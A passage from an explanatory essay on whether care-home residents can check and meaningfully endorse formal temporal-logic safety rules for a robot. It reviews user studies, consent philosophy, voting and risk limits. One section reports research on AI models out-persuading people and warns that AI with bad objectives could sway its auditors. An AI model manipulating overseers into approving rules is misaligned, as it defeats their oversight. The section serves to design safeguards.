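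LtlTalk found the intended formula in 38 of 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. Without the words of the command, it found the formula in only 9 runs. Without the questions, its first choice would have been right in 15. The initial five candidates included the right formula also in 38 runs, so the failures seem to come from the list of candidates rather than the questions. Ten of the 12 failures were on two tasks whose formulas were longer than the program's limit.

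Raising the limit solved only one of those tasks. The other was to get one item from each of two squares, in either order. LtlTalk inferred a rule that required a particular order, because the single demonstration had to visit one square first. A second demonstration fixed this. Similarly, if a resident showed the robot only once how to bring tablets and then water, it might infer that the tablets must always come first.

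Gavran and colleagues wrote the ten tasks themselves and report no human participants, so these results are not evidence about users either. LtlTalk learns only one-off tasks that require the robot to do something, which excludes rules the robot can satisfy by doing nothing, such as "Don't hurt anyone."

### Judging single cases or writing general rules

A crowdsourcing experiment suggests that verdicts on single cases can be surprisingly poor. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to set limits for an AI system that would choose among about 100 expert-written hints in a children's math game. A hint was unsafe in any situation where it would mislead the child.

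Some workers looked at one hint in one situation and said whether it applied. Others used drop-down menus to write a rule for all the situations in which a hint applied, and could see examples of situations their rule included and excluded as they worked. Mandel and colleagues spent about $109 on each method, then checked a random sample of 200 "safe" verdicts without knowing which method had produced them. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from their results.

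| | Case by case | General rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who contributed | 26 | 7 |
| "Safe" verdicts | 269 | 1,246 |
| Precision (share of "safe" verdicts that were right) | 24% | 41% |
| Cost per correct "safe" verdict | $1.70 | $0.21 |
| Wrong "safe" verdicts | 204 | 735 |

Rules were more precise and much cheaper, but they produced more than three times as many wrong "safe" verdicts, because one bad rule applies to many situations. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the test treated each verdict as independent, even though all 1,246 came from rules written by seven people. Workers also chose which job to take, and the more careful ones may have preferred writing rules.

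The low precision of single verdicts is a problem for any method that depends on them. In an earlier experiment by Mandel and colleagues, only 27 percent of "safe" verdicts were right, and nearly tripling the training made no difference. Asking for explanations helped more. When workers had to write a reason for each "yes" but not for a "no," precision rose from 30 to 87 percent in one experiment and was 73 percent in another. The numbers of verdicts were small, and these workers said "yes" much less often, but a safety rule should err on the side of caution. A care home could easily do the same by asking "Why is that all right?" whenever a resident approves a trace.

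Even so, Mandel and colleagues thought the results weren't ready for direct use and suggested that experts confirm them. They also suggested combining the methods by using verdicts on single cases to improve draft rules.

### Generated examples for reviewing a rule

Examples can also help people review a rule that someone else has written. A language model reads the original requirement and writes examples that a correct rule should accept or reject. Residents check the examples, and a computer runs them against the formula. The home can keep the examples and run them again after every revision, which guards against a fix that undoes something residents approved.

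In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) tested the first part of this process with Alloy, a formal language suited to rules about structure, such as who may enroll in which course. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 43 requirements in English and asked for three examples of each kind per requirement. Of the 258 examples, 247 (96 percent) were valid, meaning they were grammatical and agreed with a hidden correct answer. When the prompt contained no sample test cases, only 46 percent were valid, and most of the invalid ones had grammatical errors.

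They then ran the examples against thousands of wrong formulas that students had written over the years:

| Examples per requirement | Wrong formulas missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 to accept, 1 to reject | 38% |
| 2 of each | 17% |
| 3 of each | 10% |
| 4 of each | 7% |
| 5 of each | 6% |

These averages include only requirements for which every example was valid. Even with five examples of each kind, the tests caught every wrong formula for only five requirements.

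One requirement was "Only students can be enrolled in courses." The most common mistake among the students formalizing it was to write that no professor is enrolled. That formula passed two of GPT-5's examples, one with an enrolled student and one with an enrolled professor who wasn't a student. An example with someone who was both a professor and a student would have exposed the mistake, but the students who made it had assumed that nobody could be both. A reviewer with the same assumption might not think to ask for that example.

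Invalid examples often came from ambiguous wording. For "A professor cannot teach colleagues," GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, as many students had, but in the official answer it meant professors who teach a course together. Cunha and Macedo could identify the invalid examples because they had the official answers. In a care home, the residents would have to notice that an example was wrong, and the study didn't test whether people can do this.

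## Experiments on whether people can check a formal rule by reading it

Whatever method a care home uses to arrive at a rule, someone has to read the finished version and decide whether it's right. Engineers often assume that people can do this because a formula is short and each symbol has a fixed meaning, unlike the numbers inside a neural network.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable by people. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

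### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own. Sixty-two adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, judged rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule that limited what the blue team could do, and chose one of three answers:

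- The rule is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan that follows it loses.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position and speed, with a time window on each operator. In the care home, one might read:

□[0,30] (distance > 0.5)

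This formula means that the robot stays more than half a meter from the resident for the next 30 minutes. Participants saw some rules as formulas like this one and others as decision trees. A third format translated the symbols into English, with each clause on its own line.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33 percent, but half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50 percent. The gap between 45 and 50 percent is small enough to be chance. Participants did no better than someone always answering "valid", even though they had done practice questions with feedback and earned 67 cents for each right answer.

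Participants showed affirmation bias, a tendency to accept rules as valid. They were right more often than wrong on valid rules, but wrong more often than right on rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues measured the bias with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and is conventionally considered large from 0.8 upward. It was 0.82 for the valid rules and −1.12 for the rules that allowed a loss. The bias was strongest where mistakes matter most, since in a care home such a mistake would mean approving a rule that lets the robot hurt someone.

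One explanation is that people find negative information harder to process and avoid the effort. Siu and colleagues also suspect that participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found it.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored only modestly higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether their answer is right.

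Participants preferred the English version, but it didn't measurably raise their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. In Kuhn's test of Attempto, lay readers did better with English than with notation, but the sentences described static pictures. The English in the flag game followed the formula clause by clause, and a version that spelled out the consequences might have helped more.

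### One trace and every trace

Suppose the care home has this rule for a trip to room 4:

◇≤10 dispensary ∧ ◇≤30 room4

The rule requires the robot to visit the dispensary within 10 minutes and room 4 within 30. A reader probably pictures the robot collecting the tablets at 9:05 and bringing them to room 4 at 9:20, which follows the rule and is what the resident wants. But the robot could also follow the rule by going to room 4 at 9:02, without the tablets, and to the dispensary at 9:08.

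Checking a trace means deciding whether one sequence of events follows the rule, while checking the rule means deciding whether every trace that follows it is acceptable. If the robot can move in four directions or stay put each minute, a half-hour trip has 5³⁰ possible traces, or about a billion trillion. Finding one unacceptable trace that follows the rule shows that the rule is wrong, but finding acceptable ones doesn't show that it is right unless they include every trace the rule allows.

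Judging a long list of examples doesn't solve this problem either. The rules "the robot eventually delivers" and "the robot delivers within 1,000 minutes" agree on every trace shorter than 1,000 minutes. Any finite list of examples has a longest one, so residents' judgments can't distinguish "eventually" from a time limit longer than that example. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves a similar general result for linear temporal logic, the standard version without clocks. For most subsets of its operators, no finite set of accepted and rejected traces can single out one formula.

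People who have studied the logic are fairly good at judging single traces. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked 57 students in a university logic course nine such questions each and found signs of a misconception in 64 of the 513 answers. Among 29 researchers who had used the logic before, 4 of 116 answers showed such signs.

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which involved traces that violated the formula. That exception fits the bias in the flag game. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Greenman's participants had training and chose between two answers instead of three.

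### Making people show their work

Readers may stop at the first good plan they find, so Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried making them look further in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. The participants were 55 adults, most of them new to formal methods. In a simpler game, one blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten rules, and this time could answer only "valid" or "invalid."

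One group only judged the rules. The other two also had to draw routes. They could answer "valid" only after drawing three routes that followed the rule and won, and "invalid" only after drawing one that followed the rule and lost. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rule.

| | Judged only | Drew routes | Drew routes, with software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
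| Gave up | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who talked through their reasoning aloud, and the accuracy and time figures also leave out those who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Every group did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. With about 15 people per group, the study would probably have missed an improvement smaller than about 15 points. Drawing routes may therefore help a little, but it roughly doubled the time people spent.

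The rise from 45 to 65 percent may overstate the improvement, because guesses are right more often with two choices than with three. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 45 percent with three choices means they knew about 18 percent of the answers, and 65 percent with two choices means they knew about 30 percent.

Affirmation bias did not clearly reappear, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. The routes people drew suggest a related problem, however. When nobody checked the routes, people who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely than people who recognized the problem to have drawn routes that followed the rule. They apparently understood the rule well enough to draw a winning route that followed it, but didn't notice that a route could follow it and still lose.

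One participant "imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged," which is a good way to look for bad traces. A resident could similarly imagine that the robot wants to hurt someone and ask whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases and testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who do this for a living, are better at it.

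### Differences from a real review

Both experiments were small. They gave participants one session with a short tutorial and had them work by hand, which probably lowered the scores. A care home's reviewers could take a week and use software such as FRET's simulator.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real review. Everyone agreed on what counted as winning, and the researchers had an answer key. In a real review, residents may disagree about what counts as harm, and there is no answer key. The rules were also short. Those in the flag game had 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest robot behaviors need more complicated rules.

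The share of bad rules might also affect how well people check them. Half the rules in the flag game were invalid. If an engineer's drafts are nearly always sound, reviewers may get into the habit of approving them. Siu and colleagues ask how such expectations interact with affirmation bias, but they can't answer this from their experiment.

Experiments with Z, a formal language for describing software, suggest that residents may not do better with rules about their own home than with an unfamiliar game. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter's studies in the 1990s found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, particularly when a specification mentioned things in the real world.

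One of the readers' habits was matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same words as the rule. For example, given the rule "If a resident is in the elevator, the robot waits outside," a reader with this bias might search the robot's log for times when it waited outside, but only the times when it went in could reveal a violation.

Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy in Vinter's studies better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. A later study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer had more encouraging results. Knowing the symbols was evidently the easiest part for their students, who were learning them in a course on specification. The students were right 89 percent of the time about what symbols meant, 79 percent about "if … then" statements, and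 63 percent about operations that the specification described incompletely.

### How trained readers misread "until"

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a talk on using linear temporal logic to plan robots' movements. The talk's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

"Until" caused particular trouble in their surveys. Take the rule that the drawer stays locked until the robot reaches the right room:

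locked U arrived

As in the rule about answering the door, the second event has to happen eventually. Some people misread the formula as making arrival optional, and others think it requires the drawer to unlock on arrival.

| What happens | Actual meaning | "Arrival is optional" | "The drawer must unlock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer stays locked on the way and unlocks at the room | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
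| The drawer stays locked, but the robot breaks down and never arrives | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| The robot arrives, and the drawer stays locked | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

About half of the 57 students treated the second event as optional, as did 9 of 11 students from a later class and 2 of the 29 researchers.

Fewer people thought the first condition had to stop, but that mistake is more dangerous when a reviewer makes it. A resident might approve the drawer rule because she thinks it guarantees she can get to her tablets, but the rule allows the robot to stand in her room with the drawer locked all day.

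Someone can give a correct-sounding translation of a formula without understanding it. Greenman and colleagues point out that a student can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" while holding either misconception, which is one reason they added questions about traces. Before asking residents whether they approve of the rule, the care home could similarly test their understanding by asking whether it allows the drawer to stay locked after the robot arrives.

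Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The 57 students got 47 percent of their translations from English into logic wrong, and 23 percent of those from logic into English. The researchers got 28 and 15 percent wrong. However, the formulas were short, and readers only had to say what each one meant, without deciding whether it would keep anyone safe.

### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

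Engineers who work with formal methods also want help reading the notation. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 of the company's automotive engineers, all with at least some exposure to formal methods. Forty-four percent said formal notation was hard to understand, and 34 percent said it was easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves as experts, five called it hard and three easy.

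The researchers then tested the Bosch tool, which explains counterexamples, on 13 engineers. When a system breaks a rule, verification software can produce a counterexample, which is a trace that shows how. The raw output is a long formula followed by lists of variables. The tool identifies the specifications that conflict, restates them in structured English, highlights the step where things go wrong, and gives the value a variable should have had.

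The 13 engineers first worked with raw output for an airbag system, then with an explained counterexample for a power-steering system. Four identified all the conflicting specifications from the raw output, compared with 9 when they had the explanation, and the other 4 then identified some of them. The number who proposed a correct fix also rose from 4 to 9.

Most participants found the steering system harder to understand, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the experiment had no control group, and everyone had already practiced on the airbag, so Kaleeswaran and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation and how much from experience.

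This is also difficult to apply to public concerns, because what residents want isn't formally specified. The Bosch software could find a counterexample by comparing formal specifications with one another. Software can show residents a trace that a rule allows, such as the robot arriving with an empty tray, but they still have to recognize that the trace is bad.

### Plain-language explanations for programmers

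The closest recent experiment on written explanations is reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 86 programmers saw short programs paired with assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Language models had written the assertions, and each programmer judged whether ten of them were correct.

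Programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did well.

The gap between recognizing correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Ninety-two percent of participants recognized that the correct assertion was right, but only 10 percent recognized that the incorrect one was wrong. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1] because it kept repeats from the first list.

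Kaufman and colleagues required correct assertions to accept every right result but not to reject wrong ones, so an assertion that an empty list satisfies, like the one in Lahiri's example, would count as correct. The 74 percent therefore doesn't show that programmers can spot a rule that is too loose, which is the bigger worry for safety. The programmers also rated how complete each assertion was, but for correct assertions, their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs the assertion would catch.

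Some assertions came with a plain-language comment describing them, much like a back-translation. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy. When a comment left out a condition, participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent with no comment, although the researchers treat this comparison as anecdotal. Participants who saw these incomplete comments were significantly less accurate than with exact comments, and significantly more confident than with no comment.

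An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, generated the comments, but the researchers sorted them by quality themselves. A newer model might write exact comments more often, but the exact comments in the experiment weren't much help either.

These figures give a rough idea of how much one reviewer's approval raises the chance that a rule is right. Suppose 80 of 100 draft rules are right, and reviewers perform like these programmers. They would approve about 59 of the 80 right rules and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 85 percent of the approved rules would be right, compared with 80 percent of all the drafts.

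More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent, but nearly everyone makes the same mistake on some rules. Nine in ten people accepted the bad assertion about the two lists, so a majority vote would almost certainly have accepted it too.

Language models also tend to err toward accepting specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judge specifications that the same model had written. The model wrongly accepted 49 of 191 faulty ones (26 percent) and wrongly rejected 26 of 336 good ones (8 percent). The programmers were given different tasks, so this doesn't establish that the model is a better judge than they are, but it could be useful as a second check.

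Newcomb and Ochoa asked six language models to explain the formulas they wrote so that non-experts could assess them. Each explanation links phrases in the original requirement to parts of the formula. The study measured how accurately and consistently the models translate requirements, but not whether the explanations help non-experts judge the formulas.

### A game that teaches temporal logic

Training might help where explanations don't. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game for people who have never studied logic. The player is a magician whose spells work only when a temporal formula is true. A table shows the trace so far, which records whether each of four runes was on or off at each turn. The player can switch up to two runes per turn.

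A spell called "Lightning rain," for example, requires that one rune was on two turns ago, that two others were once on together, and that the fourth is on now. Enemies also have formulas, and make an extra attack whenever these are true. The player has to make some formulas true and keep others false, which often means planning several turns ahead. The formulas get longer as the game goes on, and the game includes no translation of those on the cards, so players have to work out what they mean.

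Bisping and colleagues say it might be worth studying how well people learn from the game, and suggest that anyone who finishes it has learned some temporal logic. That seems fair, but the game may not teach what a reviewer needs. None of its cards uses "until," the operator that Greenman's students often misread. It also rewards players for building one trace that satisfies a formula, which Hurley's participants could often do and still approve a bad rule. A game in which players tried to harm a resident without breaking the care home's rules would be closer to the reviewer's job.

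## The argument over endorsing rules one cannot read

Suppose the residents vote unanimously for the medicine rule. None of them can read temporal logic, so an engineer explained the formula in English before the vote. A skeptic could argue that they haven't endorsed the rule at all:

1. People can endorse something only if they understand what it is.
2. The residents don't understand the formula.
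3. They have therefore endorsed only the engineer's paraphrase, and they are taking the engineer's word that it matches the formula.

The capture-the-flag experiment supports the second premise. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, by the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001), gives a reason to accept the conclusion too. O'Neill argues that people consent to specific propositions about limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent doesn't transfer even to closely related propositions. A resident who agrees to "The robot delivers medicine within 30 minutes of a request" hasn't agreed that the robot may deliver a second dose if nobody turns off the call light.

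Most replies therefore go after the first premise.

### How much a person has to understand

Patients often agree to things they only partly understand. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined 117 studies with 22,118 participants. About 91 percent understood the nature of their study, but only 39 percent understood randomization, and 5 percent understood what a placebo was. An earlier review of 103 studies, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), found that between about 52 and 76 percent of participants understood the various parts of consent. The lowest figures in the two reviews are so far apart that the 5 percent deserves little weight, but both reviews found a lot of misunderstanding.

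In *Informed Consent* (2021), the philosophers Millum and Bromwich describe what they call the standard view, that participants did not give valid consent if they misunderstood what researchers were required to tell them. The two philosophers reject this view. They argue in an earlier paper, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. For the last condition, both sides must agree on what the consent permits. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and he thinks she wants to sketch it, his "yes" doesn't permit her to use a needle.

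Residents could meet this standard without reading a formula, but they would fail it if they approved the "whenever" rule without realizing that it can require repeat doses.

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), sets a higher standard. In one of his cases, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis, while waiting for engineers carries a 10 percent risk of death. They share no language, so the medic offers by gesture to move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty argues that this isn't valid consent because the refugee doesn't know the main risks or the alternatives, even though the medic explained as much as possible.

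He doesn't require people to understand every detail, though. A patient who doesn't understand a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is. By that standard, residents don't need to be able to read P≤0.001, but they do need to know that the rule allows about one injury a year per thousand homes, how serious an injury might be, and that the home could use a slower robot or a nurse instead.

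Dougherty also argues that refusing takes less understanding than consenting. A thumbs-down from the refugee would count against moving him, even though it would be just as uninformed as a thumbs-up. A care home could likewise take seriously a resident's objection to a rule she doesn't understand, without treating her approval as permission.

### Endorsing what the rule does

Residents could endorse a rule's consequences and leave the formula to engineers, just as a patient can agree to an appendectomy without having an opinion on the surgeon's stitches. This reply is appealing because the residents are the best judges of whether a 40-minute wait is acceptable.

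For endorsement of an unread rule to work, someone has to derive the consequences, including the bad ones, from the formula itself rather than from the sentence that inspired it. For the drawer rule, residents would need to hear that the rule allows the robot to arrive and keep the drawer locked all day. But a formula usually allows far more traces than anyone could review, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. Surgeons can choose from complications in past operations, but a new robot has no such history.

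Omitting a known consequence can invalidate a person's approval. In another of Dougherty's cases, a physician doesn't mention that removing a man's prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs the form, but the physician can't rely on his signature, because he would have refused if he had known. Dougherty is more lenient about dangers nobody could have known about, such as those of radium in 1900. Engineers have less of an excuse, since software can search a formula for bad traces before anyone votes on it.

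### Trusting a checker

Residents might instead rely on someone who reads the formula for them and is accountable for mistakes, as patients rely on surgeons, who can lose their licenses. This person should be independent of the robot's supplier and should keep a record of what they tell residents, so that residents can later show if an explanation was wrong.

Without a named checker, everyone may assume that someone else has looked. Few shoppers read online contracts, for example. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. One argument for leaving online contracts unregulated is that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because they avoid sellers with bad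 terms and so give sellers a reason to treat all customers fairly. That seems unlikely when so few people read the terms.

Even a named checker is hard to hold to account if mistakes take years to surface. A badly set bone shows up on an X-ray, but a rule that wrongly permits a rare injury could go unnoticed until after the checker has retired.

### Authorizing a representative

Legislators vote on bills they haven't read in full, and most voters read none of them. Voters have still arguably authorized the laws, because they elect the legislators, who have expert staff and can amend or repeal a law that turns out badly. Legislation also has a version of the paraphrase problem. Many British bills come with explanatory notes in plain English, but the notes are not part of the law the courts apply. Similarly, a verifier checks the formula, not the engineer's explanation of it to the residents.

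A residents' council could appoint someone to approve formulas on its behalf. That person would have to read temporal logic well and know what residents want, and the council would have to be able to replace them. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, which is why the robotic dressing project used two experts.

Some residents can't authorize anyone. In a 2026 case from Northern Ireland, the UK Supreme Court held that adults who lack the mental capacity to decide about their care can still give valid consent to confinement by showing that they are content with it. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, argues that the court mistook a mood for a decision. He points out that when the law lets someone else decide for a person who lacks capacity, it treats the result as authorization rather than as that person's consent.

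The court reasonably pointed out that such people often have meaningful views about how they live. If a resident with dementia smiles whenever the robot arrives, that is good evidence that the arrangement suits her, but it doesn't show that she endorsed the rule. The home shouldn't be the one to decide whether she approves, because it benefits if she does. Wells also argues that consent to a continuing arrangement must continue and that people must be able to withdraw it. A rule for a robot is a continuing arrangement too, and within a few years many of the residents who voted for it will have left.

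### Approving the procedure

People who vote against a law usually accept that it binds them because they accept the way it passed. Medicine, by contrast, gives a single non-expert, the patient, a veto over some treatments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. A home with one robot can't easily give every resident a veto over every rule, so its procedure must specify how much opposition blocks a rule.

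*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes mathematical answers. Markus Brill, who leads one of the ARIA projects, is a co-author. In the paper's model, people rate the options and say which ones they accept. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it disproportionately burdens a minority, or because a clearly better one exists. A minority's blocking power grows with its size. Under one version, nine residents in a home of 40 could block any one of ten proposed rules if none of the nine accepted it and all nine preferred the same eight other rules to it. The method can also identify which group blocked an option, so people can challenge the decision.

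But the mathematics takes everyone's opinion of each option as given. If all 40 residents misread the drawer rule in the same way, even a perfectly fair procedure will approve it. People also need real power over the result. Users who click "I agree" can't change the terms, so their click is weak evidence that they endorse them.

Combining these replies gives a reasonable standard for meaningful endorsement:

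- Residents know the rule's main consequences, including the worst thing it allows, and the alternatives.
- An independent person has read the formula and answers for the description that residents heard.
- Residents can block the rule, and can reopen it later.
- A named representative openly decides for anyone who can't take part.

None of this requires residents to read logic. It does require evidence that they understood the description, and a vote alone doesn't provide that.

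### Why a large majority can be wrong

The Condorcet jury theorem is a familiar defense of majority voting. It shows that if voters make their mistakes independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Adding voters has the opposite effect if each is more likely to be wrong.

To illustrate, suppose each reviewer approves a wrong rule with probability 0.6. The probability that at least 51 of 101 reviewers approve it is:

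Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from 101. The table compares this with reviewers who approve a wrong rule with probability 0.4:

| Reviewers | Majority approves the wrong rule (0.6 each) | Majority approves the wrong rule (0.4 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With a simple majority, then, adding reviewers helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. With a higher threshold, adding weaker reviewers can still help if they approve right rules more often than wrong ones. Suppose each reviewer in the middle column approves a right rule with probability 0.75. If a rule needs 68 of 101 votes, the group will approve about 97 percent of right rules and 8 percent of wrong ones. To set the threshold, the home would have to know roughly how often its reviewers make each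 kind of mistake.

Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Even the higher bar wouldn't have stopped the faulty assertion about two lists that fooled nearly all the programmers. Residents who all hear the same explanation are especially likely to make the same mistake.

### Explanations that persuade

A language model could explain the rule to each resident and answer as many questions as they have, at any hour, but it could also talk them into approving a rule they don't understand.

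Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, AI models and elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions. On a 100-point scale, the models moved agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against them.

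The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A resident who says "That was very informative" may therefore have learned something false.

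These models had instructions to persuade people on political topics. If a care home told a model to explain a rule neutrally, the model might behave quite differently. But a supplier who wants approval has a reason to build a persuasive one, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad objectives could sway the people who audit them.

If every rule in a test is right, approval rates can't show whether the model is explaining the rules or just persuading people to accept them. A better test would have the model explain both right and wrong rules. If the explanations help people understand, they should approve more of the right rules and fewer of the wrong ones. If they approve more of both, the model is persuading them.

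A second vote some months later might also help. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A home could also keep the explainer's answers short, although models limited in length and speed were still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Safeguards and their evidence

One safeguard is to have two people independently describe the formula without seeing the residents' original words. Any disagreement between their descriptions is worth investigating. As with back-translation, both descriptions could still hide the same error behind a word such as "until," so the two people should also describe the rule's consequences. No one has tested whether lay reviewers would catch more errors this way.

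Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. The home adds some rules with known faults, tells residents beforehand that it will, and counts how many they catch. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, did something similar with a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed these clauses.

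The experiments on reading formal rules also used deliberately faulty ones, so planting errors clearly works as a way to measure how well reviewers catch them. There is less evidence that it makes reviewers more careful. A useful estimate also requires a fair number of planted errors. If residents catch six out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, and even that range assumes the planted errors resemble the real ones.

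Comprehension checks have the best evidence, mostly from medicine. In the "teach-back" method, patients explain a procedure in their own words, and staff go over whatever they got wrong. The few trials of this method have generally found that it improves understanding, but getting staff to do it is difficult. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88 percent of research staff said they confirmed that participants understood, but most did so by asking whether participants had any questions. People who have missed something important may not know what to ask. The article also cites an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, in which nobody confirmed the participant's understanding in nearly 83 percent of cases.

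The route-drawing experiment is the closest test of such a check for formal rules, and it found no measurable gain in accuracy. It might work better to ask residents to describe the worst thing the robot could do without breaking the rule.

Siu and colleagues suggest another way to counter the tendency to say yes, which is to show people several rules and ask which one is valid. A resident who sees two drawer rules, only one of which makes the drawer unlock on arrival, has a reason to look for the difference. Siu and colleagues haven't tested this either.

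## Surveys of how much risk people accept

Even if a care home appoints an honest checker and holds a fair vote, someone still has to choose the highest chance of injury its safety rule will allow. Without that number, "Don't hurt anyone" would rule out every robot that moves, even a careful one.

The number also needs a unit. Suppose a supplier runs 50,000 robots, one per home, and each makes 100 deliveries a day to 40 residents. If everyone agrees on a limit of "one injury in 10,000," the rule could mean any of these:

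| One injury in 10,000 … | Injuries a year from all 50,000 robots |
|---|---|
| deliveries | 182,500 |
| resident-years (one resident, one year) | 200 |
| robot-years (one robot, one year) | 5 |
| robot lifetimes of ten years | 0.5 |

The rule must also define the harm, because a bruise is less serious than a broken hip. It must define the baseline for comparison too. Five injuries a year is an improvement if nurses' medicine carts already injure 20 people a year in those homes, but not if they injure nobody.

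Risk can also be spread unevenly among residents. At one injury in 10,000 robot-years, the average resident's risk is 1 in 400,000 a year. If one woman sits by the dispensary door all day and bears half of her home's risk, hers is 1 in 20,000 a year. Some pollution limits protect a hypothetical "maximally exposed" person who, according to Econlib, lives within 200 meters of a plant for 70 years and stays outdoors all day. Critics call that excessive because no such person exists, but a home might well have a resident who sits by the dispensary door all day.

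### Inferring a limit from accident records

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to determine the acceptable level of risk. He argued that society had found acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial and error, so the risks people already live with reveal what they accept. Researchers call this the revealed-preference approach.

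Starr reported that the public seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

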